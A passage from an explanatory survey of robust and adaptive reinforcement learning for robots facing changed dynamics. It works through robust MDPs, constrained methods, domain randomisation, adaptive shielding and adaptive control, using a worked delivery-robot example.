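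SAFI learns to stop for tasks that someone has prohibited in advance, so a change in dynamics would not make it stop a permitted task. The experiments used one training seed and no physical robots, and included only tasks for which a scripted hold had already worked. The same network produces the normal actions and the hold, so one fault could disable both. A separate backup controller would make this less likely. Whether a hold works also depends on the dynamics, since a grip that secures a dry bottle may let a wet one slip.

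## What does preparing for many possible dynamics buy, and what does it cost?

Robust policy optimisation prepares an agent before deployment, so its protection starts with the first step after a shift and doesn't depend on detecting the change. Detectors, fallbacks and requests for help can protect an agent only once the new conditions have begun. However, a robustly trained agent usually collects less reward while the dynamics stay the same, and it may have no protection against a change that the designer left out of the uncertainty set.

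### Optimising for the worst case

A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but an uncertainty set U takes the place of the single transition model. The worst-case value of a policy is its lowest expected return under any model in U. The goal is the policy for which this value is highest:

maximise over π the minimum over P in U of E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

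*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) treats the problem as a game between two players. The agent commits to a policy, and then an adversary who knows that policy picks the model of the environment in which it performs worst. The adversary is only a mathematical device, since real changes in the environment, such as frost, aren't chosen to hurt the agent.

For the delivery robot, the uncertain number is p, the chance of a fall on the short path. The adversary always picks the highest p in the set. The short path is worth 10 − 110p, and the long path is always worth 6.

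| Highest fall risk in the set | Worst value of the short path | Robust choice | Reward per trip while dry (risk 0.01) | Reward per trip in frost (risk 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.7 | Short path | 8.9 | −1 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | Long path | 6 | 6 |
| 0.10 | −1 | Long path | 6 | 6 |

If the set includes fall probabilities only up to 0.03, the robot makes the same choice as it would without any robust calculation, and in the frost it falls on one trip in ten. If the set extends to 0.05, the robot takes the long path and loses 2.9 per trip for as long as conditions stay dry. This choice also protects the robot when the fall probability is 0.10, but only because the long path has no falls in any weather. The calculation guarantees nothing for probabilities above 0.05.

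Whether the robust choice is worthwhile depends on how common frost is. It loses 2.9 on every dry trip and gains 7 on every frosty one, so on reward alone it is better if more than about 29% of trips are frosty. Its advantage is smaller over a robot that can react. Over 500 frosty trips, the long path earns 3,000, while the robot that switched to it after 20 trips earned 2,860. Forty-nine dry trips erase that advantage of 140. The only advantage left is that the prepared robot avoided two falls, so the case for preparing is strongest where the first few failures after a shift are unacceptable.

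### Choosing the worst case one step at a time

In a task with many steps, the adversary chooses transition probabilities for every state and action. Most practical methods assume that the uncertainty set U is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can make these choices independently. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, each state-action pair has its own set U(s, a) of possible next-state probabilities, and U contains every combination of choices from these sets. Under the weaker s-rectangularity, the choices are independent only between states, so the adversary chooses the probabilities for all the actions in a state together.

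With an (s, a)-rectangular set, an algorithm can work through the problem one step at a time, using the robust Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming the next state comes from the least favourable distribution in the set. Without that worst-case assumption, this is the ordinary Bellman equation. An algorithm can start with any guess for the values and repeatedly use the equation to update every state. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor γ, so 69 rounds at least halve it when γ is 0.99. Kim and Sreenath (2026) explain in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* that the values converge to a unique solution under standard conditions. A single policy without memory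 or randomness then achieves the best worst-case value from every starting state.

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a single policy can be intractable. Grand-Clément proves that computing a given policy's worst-case value can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every such problem in polynomial time. In the proof, an agent moves between places connected by one-way links, and only one place gives a reward. The adversary sets the probabilities of the moves, but those leading into each place must add up to 1, just like those leading out, so it can't choose the probabilities at each place independently. To keep the agent away from the reward for as long as possible, the adversary needs a round trip that passes through every place exactly once. Deciding whether a network contains such a trip is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

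### Why rectangular sets can be too pessimistic

Rectangularity makes the calculation feasible by letting the adversary combine worst cases that may never occur together. Suppose the short path consists of ten stretches, each with a fall risk of 0.001 when dry and 0.02 when icy, and a leaking gutter can ice over any one of them but never more than one. With one stretch icy, the total risk is about 2.9%, and the short path is still worth 6.8, more than the long one. A rectangular set also includes the case where all ten stretches are icy. The risk is then 18% and the short path appears to be worth −10, so the robot rejects it, even though it would have been the better choice whichever stretch was icy.

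Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, warn that assuming the worst case independently for each part of the model can make a policy overly conservative in high-dimensional problems. One remedy, which Grand-Clément covers under the name "lightning does not strike twice", is to assume that only a limited number of parts can be wrong.

An agent that plans with a rectangular set can also miss what it could gain by learning. Suppose the long path is closed and the robot can cross either a bridge, which is slippery only in frost, or a field, which is slippery only in a thaw. Each has a fall risk of 0.01 in its good weather and 0.10 in its bad weather. An (s, a)-rectangular set includes the impossible case in which both are slippery. In that case either crossing is worth −1, so the robot stays at home. If the set contains only the two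 real cases, choosing a crossing by coin toss is worth 3.95 per trip in either weather. Once the robot learns which weather it is in, it can earn 8.9 per trip.

Grand-Clément analyses a problem in which exactly one of two actions leads to a reward and the agent doesn't know which. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the best policy without memory has a worst-case value of 2.37, while one that uses the result of its first attempt reaches 4.29. The best robust policy can therefore be one that adapts. A designer who uses an (s, a)-rectangular set for convenience will never discover this, because such a set lets the adversary spoil both actions at once, which reduces the value to 0.

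### Adding a safety limit

A robust constrained Markov decision process also requires the policy to respect its safety limit under every model in the set:

maximise over π the minimum over P in U of E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d for every P in U

For the delivery robot, the limit can succeed where the robust reward failed. If the models in the set go no higher than 0.03 falls per trip on the short path, reward alone still favours that path. A limit of 0.02 falls per trip rules it out, because the worst model in the set exceeds the limit. The robot therefore takes the long path and is prepared for the frost.

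The model that is worst for reward need not be the one that is worst for safety. A heavy load might slow a robot down and so reduce its reward, while a light one might make it more likely to tip over. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, therefore keep two worst-case models. Their algorithm, RCPO, makes each update in two steps:

1. It estimates the model in the set that is worst for the current policy's reward, then changes the policy slightly to earn more under that model.
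2. It estimates the model that is worst for safety, then moves the policy to the nearest one that appears to respect the limit under that model.

If the current policy satisfies the safety limit, the theorem guarantees that an update can lower the worst-case reward or violate the limit only by amounts proportional to √δ, where δ caps the size of the update. The safety bound also includes a term for errors in estimating the worst-case models. If the current policy already violates the limit, as it may early in training, both bounds loosen as the violation grows. Even when the policy starts within the limit, the constants are so large that, with four actions and γ = 0.99, δ would have to be below about 10⁻¹³ to guarantee that an update lowers the worst-case reward by less than 1 on a scale of 100. No practical algorithm takes such small steps, so the experiments are better evidence than the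 theorem.

On three small problems, Sun and colleagues compared RCPO with a constrained method that ignores model uncertainty and a robust method that ignores the constraint. In a gambling problem, RCPO satisfied the constraint throughout training and earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained method, while both alternatives violated the constraint. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses slippery ice between holes, only RCPO satisfied the constraint, and it also earned more reward than the other constrained method. All three methods satisfied the constraint in the third problem, so it doesn't distinguish them on safety. Sun and colleagues also tested a neural-network version on a simulated robot that gathers objects. When they disturbed the environment with random noise, RCPO earned much more reward than two non-robust constrained methods and still satisfied its constraint.

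### When a price on violations doesn't work

The usual way to solve a constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which replaces the limit with a penalty weighted by λ. The algorithm maximises reward minus λ times the amount by which the policy misses the limit, and adjusts λ until the limit holds. In ordinary constrained Markov decision processes, under mild conditions, the best λ gives the same optimal value as the original problem, a property called strong duality. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that strong duality can fail when the dynamics are uncertain.

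The counterexample has two states, like a robot that is either working or charging. Each step of work earns a reward of 1. Each step of charging adds 1 to a separate total, which must reach a minimum. While working, the robot can carry on or try to reach the charger, and an attempt fails with probability p, leaving it at work. After one step of charging, it returns to work. The designer knows only that p lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The worst case for reward is p = 0.25, because most attempts succeed and interrupt the work, while the worst case for charging is p = 0.75, because most attempts fail.

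Let γ be 0.5. If p were known, discounted work and discounted charging would always add up to 2, so the trade-off between them would be a straight line. With separate worst cases, the guaranteed amount of work W and the guaranteed amount of charging C instead satisfy

W = (2 − C) / (1 + C)

At one end of this curve, the robot never tries to charge, which gives W = 2 and C = 0. At the other end, it tries at every opportunity, which gives W = 1.45 and C = 0.22. Between them, the curve lies below the straight line joining the two ends, so the best policy for any value of λ is always at one of the ends.

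Suppose the robot must charge at least 0.1. The best policy tries to charge 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727, while the Lagrangian method's best value is 1.755, which no such policy can achieve while meeting the requirement. (Ma and colleagues' illustration requires a total of 1, which no policy in the example can reach, so these figures apply their formulas to 0.1.) The values differ by less than 2%, but an algorithm that always picks the best policy for the current Lagrange multiplier would make the robot either never charge or charge more than twice as much as it needs to. Ma and colleagues note that the gap doesn't prove that every multiplier-based algorithm fails, since one that adjusts the policy and multiplier gradually might still settle on the right policy.

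### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Ma and colleagues avoid prices altogether. Their algorithm, RRPO, treats reward as one more quantity with a minimum, and raises that minimum as better policies turn up. In each round, it estimates the worst-case reward and the worst-case value of every safety quantity, and then does one of three things:

1. If the policy meets every safety limit and the current reward target, within a tolerance, the algorithm saves the policy and sets the target to its reward.
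2. If the policy breaks a safety limit by more than the tolerance, the algorithm improves that safety quantity and ignores reward for the moment.
3. If the policy is safe but falls short of the reward target, the algorithm improves its reward.

At the end, it returns the best policy it saved. An earlier method, CRPO, also switches between improving reward and repairing violations, but it does not save its best safe policy and can oscillate near the limit.

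After T rounds, RRPO's expected shortfall in worst-case reward is guaranteed to be at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, and the same holds for any violation. Here c is the diameter of the uncertainty set, the largest share of probability that can differ between two of its models for any state and action. More computation shrinks only the first term, so the guarantee is weakest for the wide sets that a designer needs to protect against large shifts. The first version of the paper left out the second term, and Ma and colleagues corrected the proof after readers found the error in an open review. The proof assumes that the algorithm can estimate worst-case values accurately and that every policy visits every state often enough, even under its worst-case model.

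The experiments were small. In one, the agent trained in a deterministic 4 × 6 grid and was tested in a version where it slipped at random. CRPO learned the shortest route, which ran past cells the agent had to avoid. RRPO learned a longer route that was still safe when the agent slipped. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the safety constraint limited speed, and the worst case was a 20% increase in gravity. Both algorithms reached the goal in normal gravity, but RRPO broke the speed limit much less in the stronger gravity. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the constraint limited energy use. A robust method without constraints ran fastest but used too much energy. Among the methods that stayed within the limit, RRPO did better than the price-based one.

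### Approximating the worst case with neural networks

When a robot's joint angles are continuous, there are too many states to compute an exact minimum in each one. Kim and Sreenath's method, RAPO, approximates the minimum. Its uncertainty set contains every distribution whose KL divergence from the nominal one is at most ε. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the delivery robot on the short path, ε = 0.013 covers fall risks up to 0.03, ε = 0.041 covers risks up to 0.05, and covering the frost takes ε = 0.144.

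Searching through all these distributions is impractical, but a known identity reduces the search to a single number η:

min over p of E[V] = max over η > 0 of ( −(1/η) log E₀[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η )

E₀ is the average under the nominal dynamics, and V is the value of the next state. The exponential gives more weight to bad outcomes, and a larger η increases that weight. For the robot with ε = 0.041, the best η is about 0.015. This multiplies the odds of a fall by about 5.2, which raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.05. The formula then gives 4.5, the same worst-case value as before.

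RAPO trains a small network to predict a suitable η for each state instead of solving for it each time. It also trains the policy on several simulators with different physical parameters, and uses a simulator more often the worse the policy does in it. If all simulators start with equal weight, simulator k gets a new weight proportional to exp(−βhₖ), where hₖ is the policy's average value in that simulator. With β = 0.5, three simulators with values of 10, 8 and 4 would get about 4%, 11% and 84% of the weight.

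The second part compensates for a limitation of the first. The KL divergence is infinite if the new dynamics make something possible that was impossible before. A KL set around a deterministic simulator therefore contains only that simulator, however large the budget, and reweighting cannot make a bridge move if it never moved in training. The designer still has to think of the relevant changes and put them into the simulators.

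Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on Walker2D, the simulated two-legged robot, after training with masses, friction and other parameters within 20% of normal. Within that range, RAPO's returns were close to those of the standard algorithm PPO. With changes of up to 50%, PPO's returns collapsed, those of PPO with domain randomisation declined more slowly, and RAPO's declined only modestly. They also tested RAPO on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 metres long. The test doubled both maximums and the range of random forces.

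| Method | Tracking error in training conditions | Tracking error in changed conditions | Crashes in changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
| EPOpt, which trains on its worst episodes | 9.1 cm | 13.9 cm | 16% |
| RARL, which trains against a learned opponent | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

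RAPO lost almost no performance in training conditions, though it needed more computation per step. The tracking errors leave out flights that crashed, which makes the other four methods look more accurate than they were. The crash rates are also uncertain. Kim and Sreenath report a sample of 20 flights, but crash rates of 12% and 16% aren't possible with 20 flights. If the sample really was 20, a method with no crashes could still have a true crash rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The mass and cable length also stayed the same throughout each flight, so the test doesn't cover loads that shift in mid-air.

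Lin and colleagues build the uncertainty set from data instead of choosing it by hand. They train several models on the same recorded transitions and, at each step, use whichever predicts the worst outcome. The models' predictions differ more where data are scarce, so the policy takes fewer risks there than where data are plentiful. This protects against a lack of data, but not necessarily against a change in dynamics. If every recording comes from dry ground, the models may all make similar predictions, and none will account for frost.

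### What Robust Gymnasium found

Gu and colleagues used their benchmark to test both standard algorithms and ones designed for robustness. One robust algorithm, OMPO, performed much worse on a four-legged robot when gravity and wind varied than when they were constant. It also performed worse on a one-legged hopping robot when torso and foot length changed. Gu and colleagues also varied the arrangement of the scene in two robot-arm tasks, opening a door and lifting an object. There, an algorithm called RSC performed better than two other robust methods but was slow to train.

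Two constrained algorithms were tested on Walker2D with random noise in either the robot's actions or the safety cost it observed. CRPO, which RRPO extends, deteriorated quickly. PCRPO held up well and even did better with noise than without it. Noise in the actions changes the dynamics, whereas noise in the observed cost changes only what the agent learns about its own safety.

In all these tests of robust and constrained algorithms, the disturbance was already present during training, so they measure how well an algorithm learns in a disturbed environment, not how well a trained policy copes with its first disturbance. When Gu and colleagues added noise to the observations or actions of standard algorithms on HalfCheetah, performance fell fastest if the noise appeared only after training.

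### Limiting the loss outside the set

A robust policy comes with a promise for every model in the set and none for the models just outside it. The delivery robot with a set that stops at 0.03 is an example, since nothing in its calculation distinguishes a risk of 0.04 from one of 0.40. Ruan and colleagues (2023) propose an alternative in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*. The designer chooses a target return τ instead of an uncertainty set, and the algorithm looks for the policy whose shortfall grows most slowly as the dynamics move away from the nominal model P₀. In its simplest form, the problem is:

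minimise k, subject to τ − (return under P) ≤ k · distance(P, P₀) for every P

Under the nominal dynamics the distance is zero, so the policy has to reach the target. Under other dynamics it may fall short by at most k times the size of the shift, so the guarantee weakens gradually and has no cutoff.

Suppose the delivery robot's target is 7 per trip, and the distance is the increase in fall risk. The long path averages 6 in both conditions, so it can't reach the target alone. The short path averages 8.9 when dry, but it loses 1.1 for each extra percentage point of risk and averages −1 in the frost. The best compromise is to take the short path on a random 34% of trips and the long path on the rest. The robot then averages 7 when the path is dry, loses only 0.38 per percentage point, and still averages 3.6 in the frost.

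This approach suits a designer who can say what return is good enough but not how far the dynamics might change. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments, the policies reached targets well above the highest return that robust Markov decision processes could guarantee in the worst case. But a policy that loses reward only gradually can still be unsafe. In the frost, the robot with a target of 7 falls on 3.4% of its trips, which exceeds the limit of 2%. The target causes these falls, because the robot can't earn 7 without sometimes taking the short path. With a target of 6 or less, it would take only the long path and k would be zero.

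### Domain randomisation optimises an average

Domain randomisation maximises the average return and has no adversary. If the delivery robot's fall risk varies evenly between 0.01 and 0.05 in training, the average risk is 0.03 and the short path is worth 6.7 on average, so the robot takes it. With robust optimisation over the same range, the robot takes the long path.

A robot can also meet a safety limit on average but exceed it on some days. If the risk varies evenly between 0.01 and 0.03, the short path causes an average of 0.02 falls per trip, which just meets the limit. On the worst days it causes 0.03, which is 50% over the limit.

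The designer also has to decide how widely to vary the parameters. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains that a policy trained for very different dynamics may favour actions that are tolerable in all of them, which makes it slower and less precise on the normal robot. Unrealistic combinations of parameters can also lead it to learn the wrong behaviour. For precise tasks, Lee recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain. This works well when the engineer has measured the robot's mass imperfectly, but it helps less with future changes, because the engineer can't find out how icy a path may become by measuring it when it is dry.

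A controlled study from July 2026 tested how much coverage helps. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks. PPO learns only from fresh experience, SAC reuses old experience, and TD-MPC2 learns a model of the dynamics and plans with it. Hamed and colleagues trained each without randomisation and with four increasingly wide ranges for mass, damping, motor strength, friction and limb length. They then tested the policies, without further learning, in 15 environments close to normal and 15 with larger shifts. The ranges for mass show the design:

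| Condition | Mass relative to normal |
|---|---|
| Narrow training range | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Moderate training range | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| Broad training range | 0.70 to 1.30 |
| Extensive training range | 0.50 to 1.80 |
| Tests with larger shifts | 0.70 to 0.85, or 1.15 to 1.30 |

The broad and extensive ranges did not consistently give the best results in the tests with larger shifts, even though only they include all of those conditions, so coverage is not all that matters. On a task where a finger spins an object, the narrow range worked well for all three algorithms, although every test with larger shifts lay outside it. On two walking tasks, randomisation improved SAC substantially. In several other combinations of task and algorithm, wider ranges made performance worse. None of the three algorithms benefited from randomisation more consistently than the others.

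Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wider range makes learning harder and gives the agent less experience of any one set of conditions. The loss of experience is severe when several parameters vary at once. If the simulator draws all five parameters independently, about one episode in 600 from the extensive range has every parameter within the narrow range, compared with about one in 37 from the broad range. A policy trained on the extensive range therefore gets very little practice in the conditions it will probably meet most often.

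For each setting, Hamed and colleagues tested only the best of several training runs, so their results show what randomisation can achieve rather than how a typical run performs. They also measured returns rather than safety violations, so a policy with a high average return might still have fallen more often in the shifted conditions.

Covering more dynamics also takes more training time, although simulation can shorten it. With 2,048 simulations running in parallel, PPO often produced a good policy sooner than SAC or TD-MPC2 did in their usual single-simulation form, even though PPO needed more experience. Even with faster simulation, the policy is still a compromise, because it has to respond to each state in the same way whether the robot is light or heavy. A policy that could infer the current dynamics would not have to make that compromise, and fine-tuning might let it handle dynamics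 outside the range the designer foresaw.

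## Can an agent adjust without relearning its policy?

A policy can treat dry and icy ground differently if it can tell them apart. Suppose the delivery robot's policy receives the current fall risk p as an extra input during training. It can then learn to take the short path when p is below 0.036 and the long path otherwise. When frost raises p from 0.01 to 0.10, the robot switches to the long path without any change to the policy's weights. After deployment nobody supplies p, so the agent has to estimate it from recent transitions, for example from how far its wheels slip when it brakes.

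Engineers use such estimates in two main ways. They can give the estimate to the policy, which then acts differently, or to a correcting controller between the policy and the motors, so that the machine responds to commands as it did in training.

### Inferring the hidden conditions

Kumar, Fu and colleagues introduced an influential early version of the first approach, Rapid Motor Adaptation, in *RMA* (2021). They trained a policy for a four-legged robot in simulation, giving it 17 properties of the robot and its surroundings, such as payload and friction, compressed into eight numbers. They then trained a second network to predict these numbers from the last half second of states and actions. On the real robot, the second network updates its estimate ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second. Without further training, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass with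 no failures in their trials. It also succeeded in 70% of trials on a flight of stairs, although its training had not included stairs.

The eight numbers only have to lead to the right action, so they don't have to describe the world correctly. For example, they may not need to distinguish a heavier load from weaker motors if both have nearly the same effect on the robot's movements. This estimate takes time to adjust, because just after a shift, most of the half-second history still comes from the old conditions. In *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a similar estimate for a boat took about one second to settle after an abrupt change in inertia and damping.

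How the agent uses its estimate of the dynamics also matters. *PrivilegedDreamer* (Byrd, Crandell and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate estimator to DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy inside that model. Both the model and the policy receive the estimate. On five simulated tasks with a hidden mass, friction or motor strength, the estimate came within 5% of the true value in a few steps. The average score was 669, compared with 473 for plain DreamerV2. A version that learned to output the estimate but didn't pass it to the policy scored 442. Rapid Motor Adaptation scored 369, but Byrd and colleagues suspect that two million training steps were too few for it.

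### How Adaptive Shielding works

Knowing the dynamics perfectly doesn't make an agent safe. Kwon and colleagues trained six safe reinforcement learning algorithms in simulations where gravity, friction and other properties changed between episodes, and gave the algorithms the true values. For a simple simulated robot, the total return fell from 25.9 under fixed dynamics to 16.5 under changing dynamics, and the total safety cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4.

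Their own method, Adaptive Shielding, therefore uses its estimate twice. The policy receives it as an input, and a shield uses it to predict what each proposed action will do. The estimate comes from a function encoder, which writes the next state as a weighted sum:

s′ ≈ b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a)

The functions g are neural networks, which Kwon and colleagues trained on 1,000 episodes with varied dynamics and then froze. Only the weights b change during deployment. The agent chooses them by least squares, minimising the sum of squared differences between the predicted and observed next states. With a handful of functions, this takes little computation.

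Suppose the delivery robot needs only one function, and braking reduces its speed by b times the brake setting. On dry ground, b is 0.50. On ice, the robot slows by 0.08 metres per second at setting 1 and 0.21 at setting 2. The least-squares estimate of b is now (1 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.21) / (1² + 2²) = 0.10, so the robot expects braking to be a fifth as strong as on dry ground. The robot has to brake to get the data for this estimate.

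Kwon and colleagues also add a penalty during training, which lowers the value of actions in regions where the policy acts often and expects high safety costs. An action that the policy rarely takes gets almost no penalty, however dangerous it is, so the penalty mainly discourages dangerous habits. The shield then works as follows at every step:

1. If the robot is so far from every hazard that one step can't bring it into danger, the policy acts freely.
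2. Otherwise, the policy draws several candidate actions.
3. The function encoder predicts the next state for each candidate.
4. The shield gives each candidate a score, which is its predicted clearance minus 2m. Clearance is the distance to the nearest hazard beyond the required minimum, and m is a margin for prediction error. The margin counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the hazard may both be wrong.
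5. If any scores are positive, the shield picks at random among the highest-scoring safe candidates. If none are, it uses the candidate with the highest score.

For example, if three candidates have predicted clearances of 0.18, 0.12 and 0.07 metres, a margin of 0.05 metres gives them scores of 0.08, 0.02 and −0.03, so the first two pass. With a margin of 0.10 metres, none passes, and the shield uses the first one instead of switching to a fallback. It can brake hard only if the policy proposes hard braking.

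The margin comes from conformal prediction, which sets a bound by ranking earlier prediction errors. A fixed ranking loses its guarantee when the dynamics change. Kwon and colleagues therefore use the adaptive version that Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It keeps adjusting αₜ, the share of past errors that the margin leaves uncovered:

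αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + κ(δ − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, δ is the target share of misses, and κ is a step size. With a target of 2% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0049, which widens the margin, and each success raises αₜ by 0.0001. It takes 49 successes to offset one miss, so the rule pushes the share of misses towards 2%.

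### How well the shield worked

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in simulation with two robots, a simple Point robot and a Car robot. Each had to reach goals, press buttons, push an object and drive in circles without entering hazards or leaving a safe area. In each training episode, the researchers multiplied gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. To test outside this range, they used factors between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, except that damping in the circle task used only the higher range. They compared their method with six others that received the true factors, and trained every method with three random seeds.

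In the shifted tests, combining the shield with the training penalty consistently gave one of the best trade-offs between return and violations. Two of the established algorithms, CPO and Saute, also had few violations but had lower returns, and the rest varied widely. Kwon and colleagues added two hazards to every shifted test except the circle task, so the results on the other tasks reflect both the new dynamics and the extra hazards.

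The advantage was less clear under dynamics from the training range. The table compares the full method, using ten candidate actions, with RCPO, the algorithm it builds on. The last column, from separate runtime measurements, shows how often the robot was close enough to danger for the shield to start checking candidates.

| Robot and task | Steps with a violation, RCPO | Steps with a violation, full method | Steps that triggered the shield |
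|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 2.50% | 2.29% | 15.5% |
| Point, button | 1.69% | 1.98% | 29.1% |
| Point, push | 0.63% | 0.65% | 7.5% |
| Point, circle | 2.47% | 2.16% | 7.3% |
| Car, goal | 2.23% | 1.84% | 18.1% |
| Car, button | 1.89% | 1.92% | 27.5% |
| Car, push | 0.60% | 0.86% | 25.7% |
| Car, circle | 1.58% | 1.44% | 7.3% |

The full method roughly matched an algorithm that knows the true factors, which is an achievement because it has to infer them. It had fewer violations in four cases and more in the other four, and most of the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds. The method sometimes helped much more when it was built on a weaker algorithm. With PPO-Lag as the base, violations by the Point robot in the circle task fell from 13.4% to 2.4% of steps.

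Increasing the number of candidates from five to fifty didn't reliably help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction errors, which can give a dangerous action a high score. The method made episodes take 5% to 45% longer to run.

### A guarantee that needs a safe action

Kwon and colleagues prove the following limit on the long-run share of steps with a violation:

violation rate ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

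Here δ is the probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ is the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the safety check. The proof counts every such step as a violation. On all other steps, a violation can occur only if the prediction error exceeds the margin, which happens with probability at most δ.

| Steps with no safe action, ε̄ | Limit on violations when δ = 0.02 |
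|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.01 | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 51% |

The theorem allows ε̄ to be anything from 0 to 1, so it guarantees little until someone shows that safe actions are usually available. The shield can run out of safe candidates only when it is checking them, so its trigger rates give a rough upper limit on ε̄ in the tested conditions. That limit is about 9% for the circle tasks and 30% for the Point robot's button task, and the measured violation rates were far lower.

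A dynamics shift can raise ε̄ sharply, especially because the shield usually looks only one or two steps ahead. The car from the earlier example needs 51 metres to stop from 10 metres per second on ice, so if it is 20 metres from a wall, braking can no longer prevent a crash. But with control steps of 0.05 seconds, the car moves only half a metre per step, so a one-step prediction shows no danger until the wall is very near. By then, no available action passes the check. The shield needs either a longer horizon, which makes predictions less accurate, or a policy that has already learned to slow down when its estimate of friction falls.

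### Why the first moments remain exposed

The theorem assumes that each prediction has at least a 98% chance of staying within the margin. After an arbitrary shift, adaptive conformal prediction controls only the average miss rate over the whole stream of predictions, which *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as a weaker guarantee. The limit on the long-run violation rate changes only slightly. When ε̄ is 0.1, adding the average miss rate to the share of steps with no safe action gives a limit of 12% instead of 11.8%.

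For the moments after a shift, the difference is crucial. A 2% average allows 20 misses in 1,000 steps, and all 20 could come immediately after the robot reaches the ice. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, the actual share of misses differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + κ) / (κT)

With α₁ = 0.02 and κ = 0.005, this is 197/T. After 100 steps, the bound is above 1, so it rules out nothing. After 1,000 steps, it still allows a miss rate of almost 22%, and it takes 19,700 steps to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is close to the best possible for the period just after the method starts, unless the designer knows the starting value is good.

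A larger step size speeds up the correction but makes the margin erratic. With κ = 0.05, the bound falls to about 21/T, but a single miss pushes αₜ from 0.02 to below zero, where the margin becomes infinite and no action can pass the shield. It takes about 30 successful predictions for the margin to become finite again. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a later method that adjusts to the size of the shift and has bounds for shorter periods. Like the original, it relies on past errors, so the margin widens only after the first bad prediction.

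The least-squares estimate can also lag. If the delivery robot uses its latest 100 braking steps, all at the same setting, and ten of them were on ice, it estimates b as 0.46. The true value is 0.10, so the estimate predicts more than four times the braking the robot will get. Discarding the old transitions would correct the estimate sooner, but the robot first has to detect the change.

Kwon and colleagues' experiments don't test dynamics that change during an episode. The shield collects prediction errors for the first 100 steps of each episode without applying the margin, so in a 1,000-step episode the robot spends the first tenth under unfamiliar dynamics with no allowance for prediction error. A designer who expects changes during operation could start with a wide margin or a low speed, then narrow the margin or raise the speed as evidence accumulates.

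### Making the machine respond as before

The second approach is to try to cancel the shift so that the policy doesn't have to change its behaviour. In model-reference adaptive control, an engineer specifies a reference model, which describes how the machine should respond to a command. A controller between the policy and the motors then adjusts its settings until the real machine follows the reference model.

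Vernade and colleagues demonstrate this on a simple system that behaves like a robot joint. Let θ be the joint's angle, v its speed and u the input from the controller. The joint obeys

acceleration = u − fv − θ

where f is friction. The controller receives a desired angle r and computes

u = k₁r + k₂θ + k₃v

The numbers k are called gains. Together, the joint and controller have an effective friction of f − k₃, where f is the joint's own friction. In the demonstration, the reference model has a friction of 20, and f suddenly drops from 20 to 0.2. The ideal k₃ therefore changes from 0 to −19.8, so that the motor supplies the missing friction.

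The controller doesn't know the new friction. It uses the difference e between the joint's actual state and the state of the reference model, and for a single input it updates the gains by

K ← K − Γ w BᵀPe

K is the list of gains, w contains the signals they multiply (r, θ and v), and B describes how the input affects the state. The designer chooses the step sizes Γ and the weights P. Suppose the joint is at the right angle but moves at 3 radians per second while the reference model moves at 2. The speed and the error are both positive, so the rule lowers k₃, which adds friction and slows the joint.

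The stability proof for this rule combines the squared tracking error and the squared errors in the gains into one energy-like quantity. The update cancels the terms that contain the unknown gain errors, so the quantity decreases whenever the tracking error isn't zero. The machine therefore ends up following the reference model, even though the gains may never reach their ideal values. In a digital controller, which acts in discrete time steps, the proof usually holds only with small step sizes or other safeguards.

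The proof doesn't guarantee that the error will be small right after the dynamics change. Suppose there is one uncertain gain, the weights are all 1, the step size is g, and a shift suddenly makes the gain wrong by 2. The energy-like quantity starts at 4/g, so the tracking error can reach at most 2/√g. To guarantee that it never exceeds 0.5, g must be at least 16. A larger g speeds up adaptation and tightens this limit, but a digital controller can become unstable if its steps are too large.

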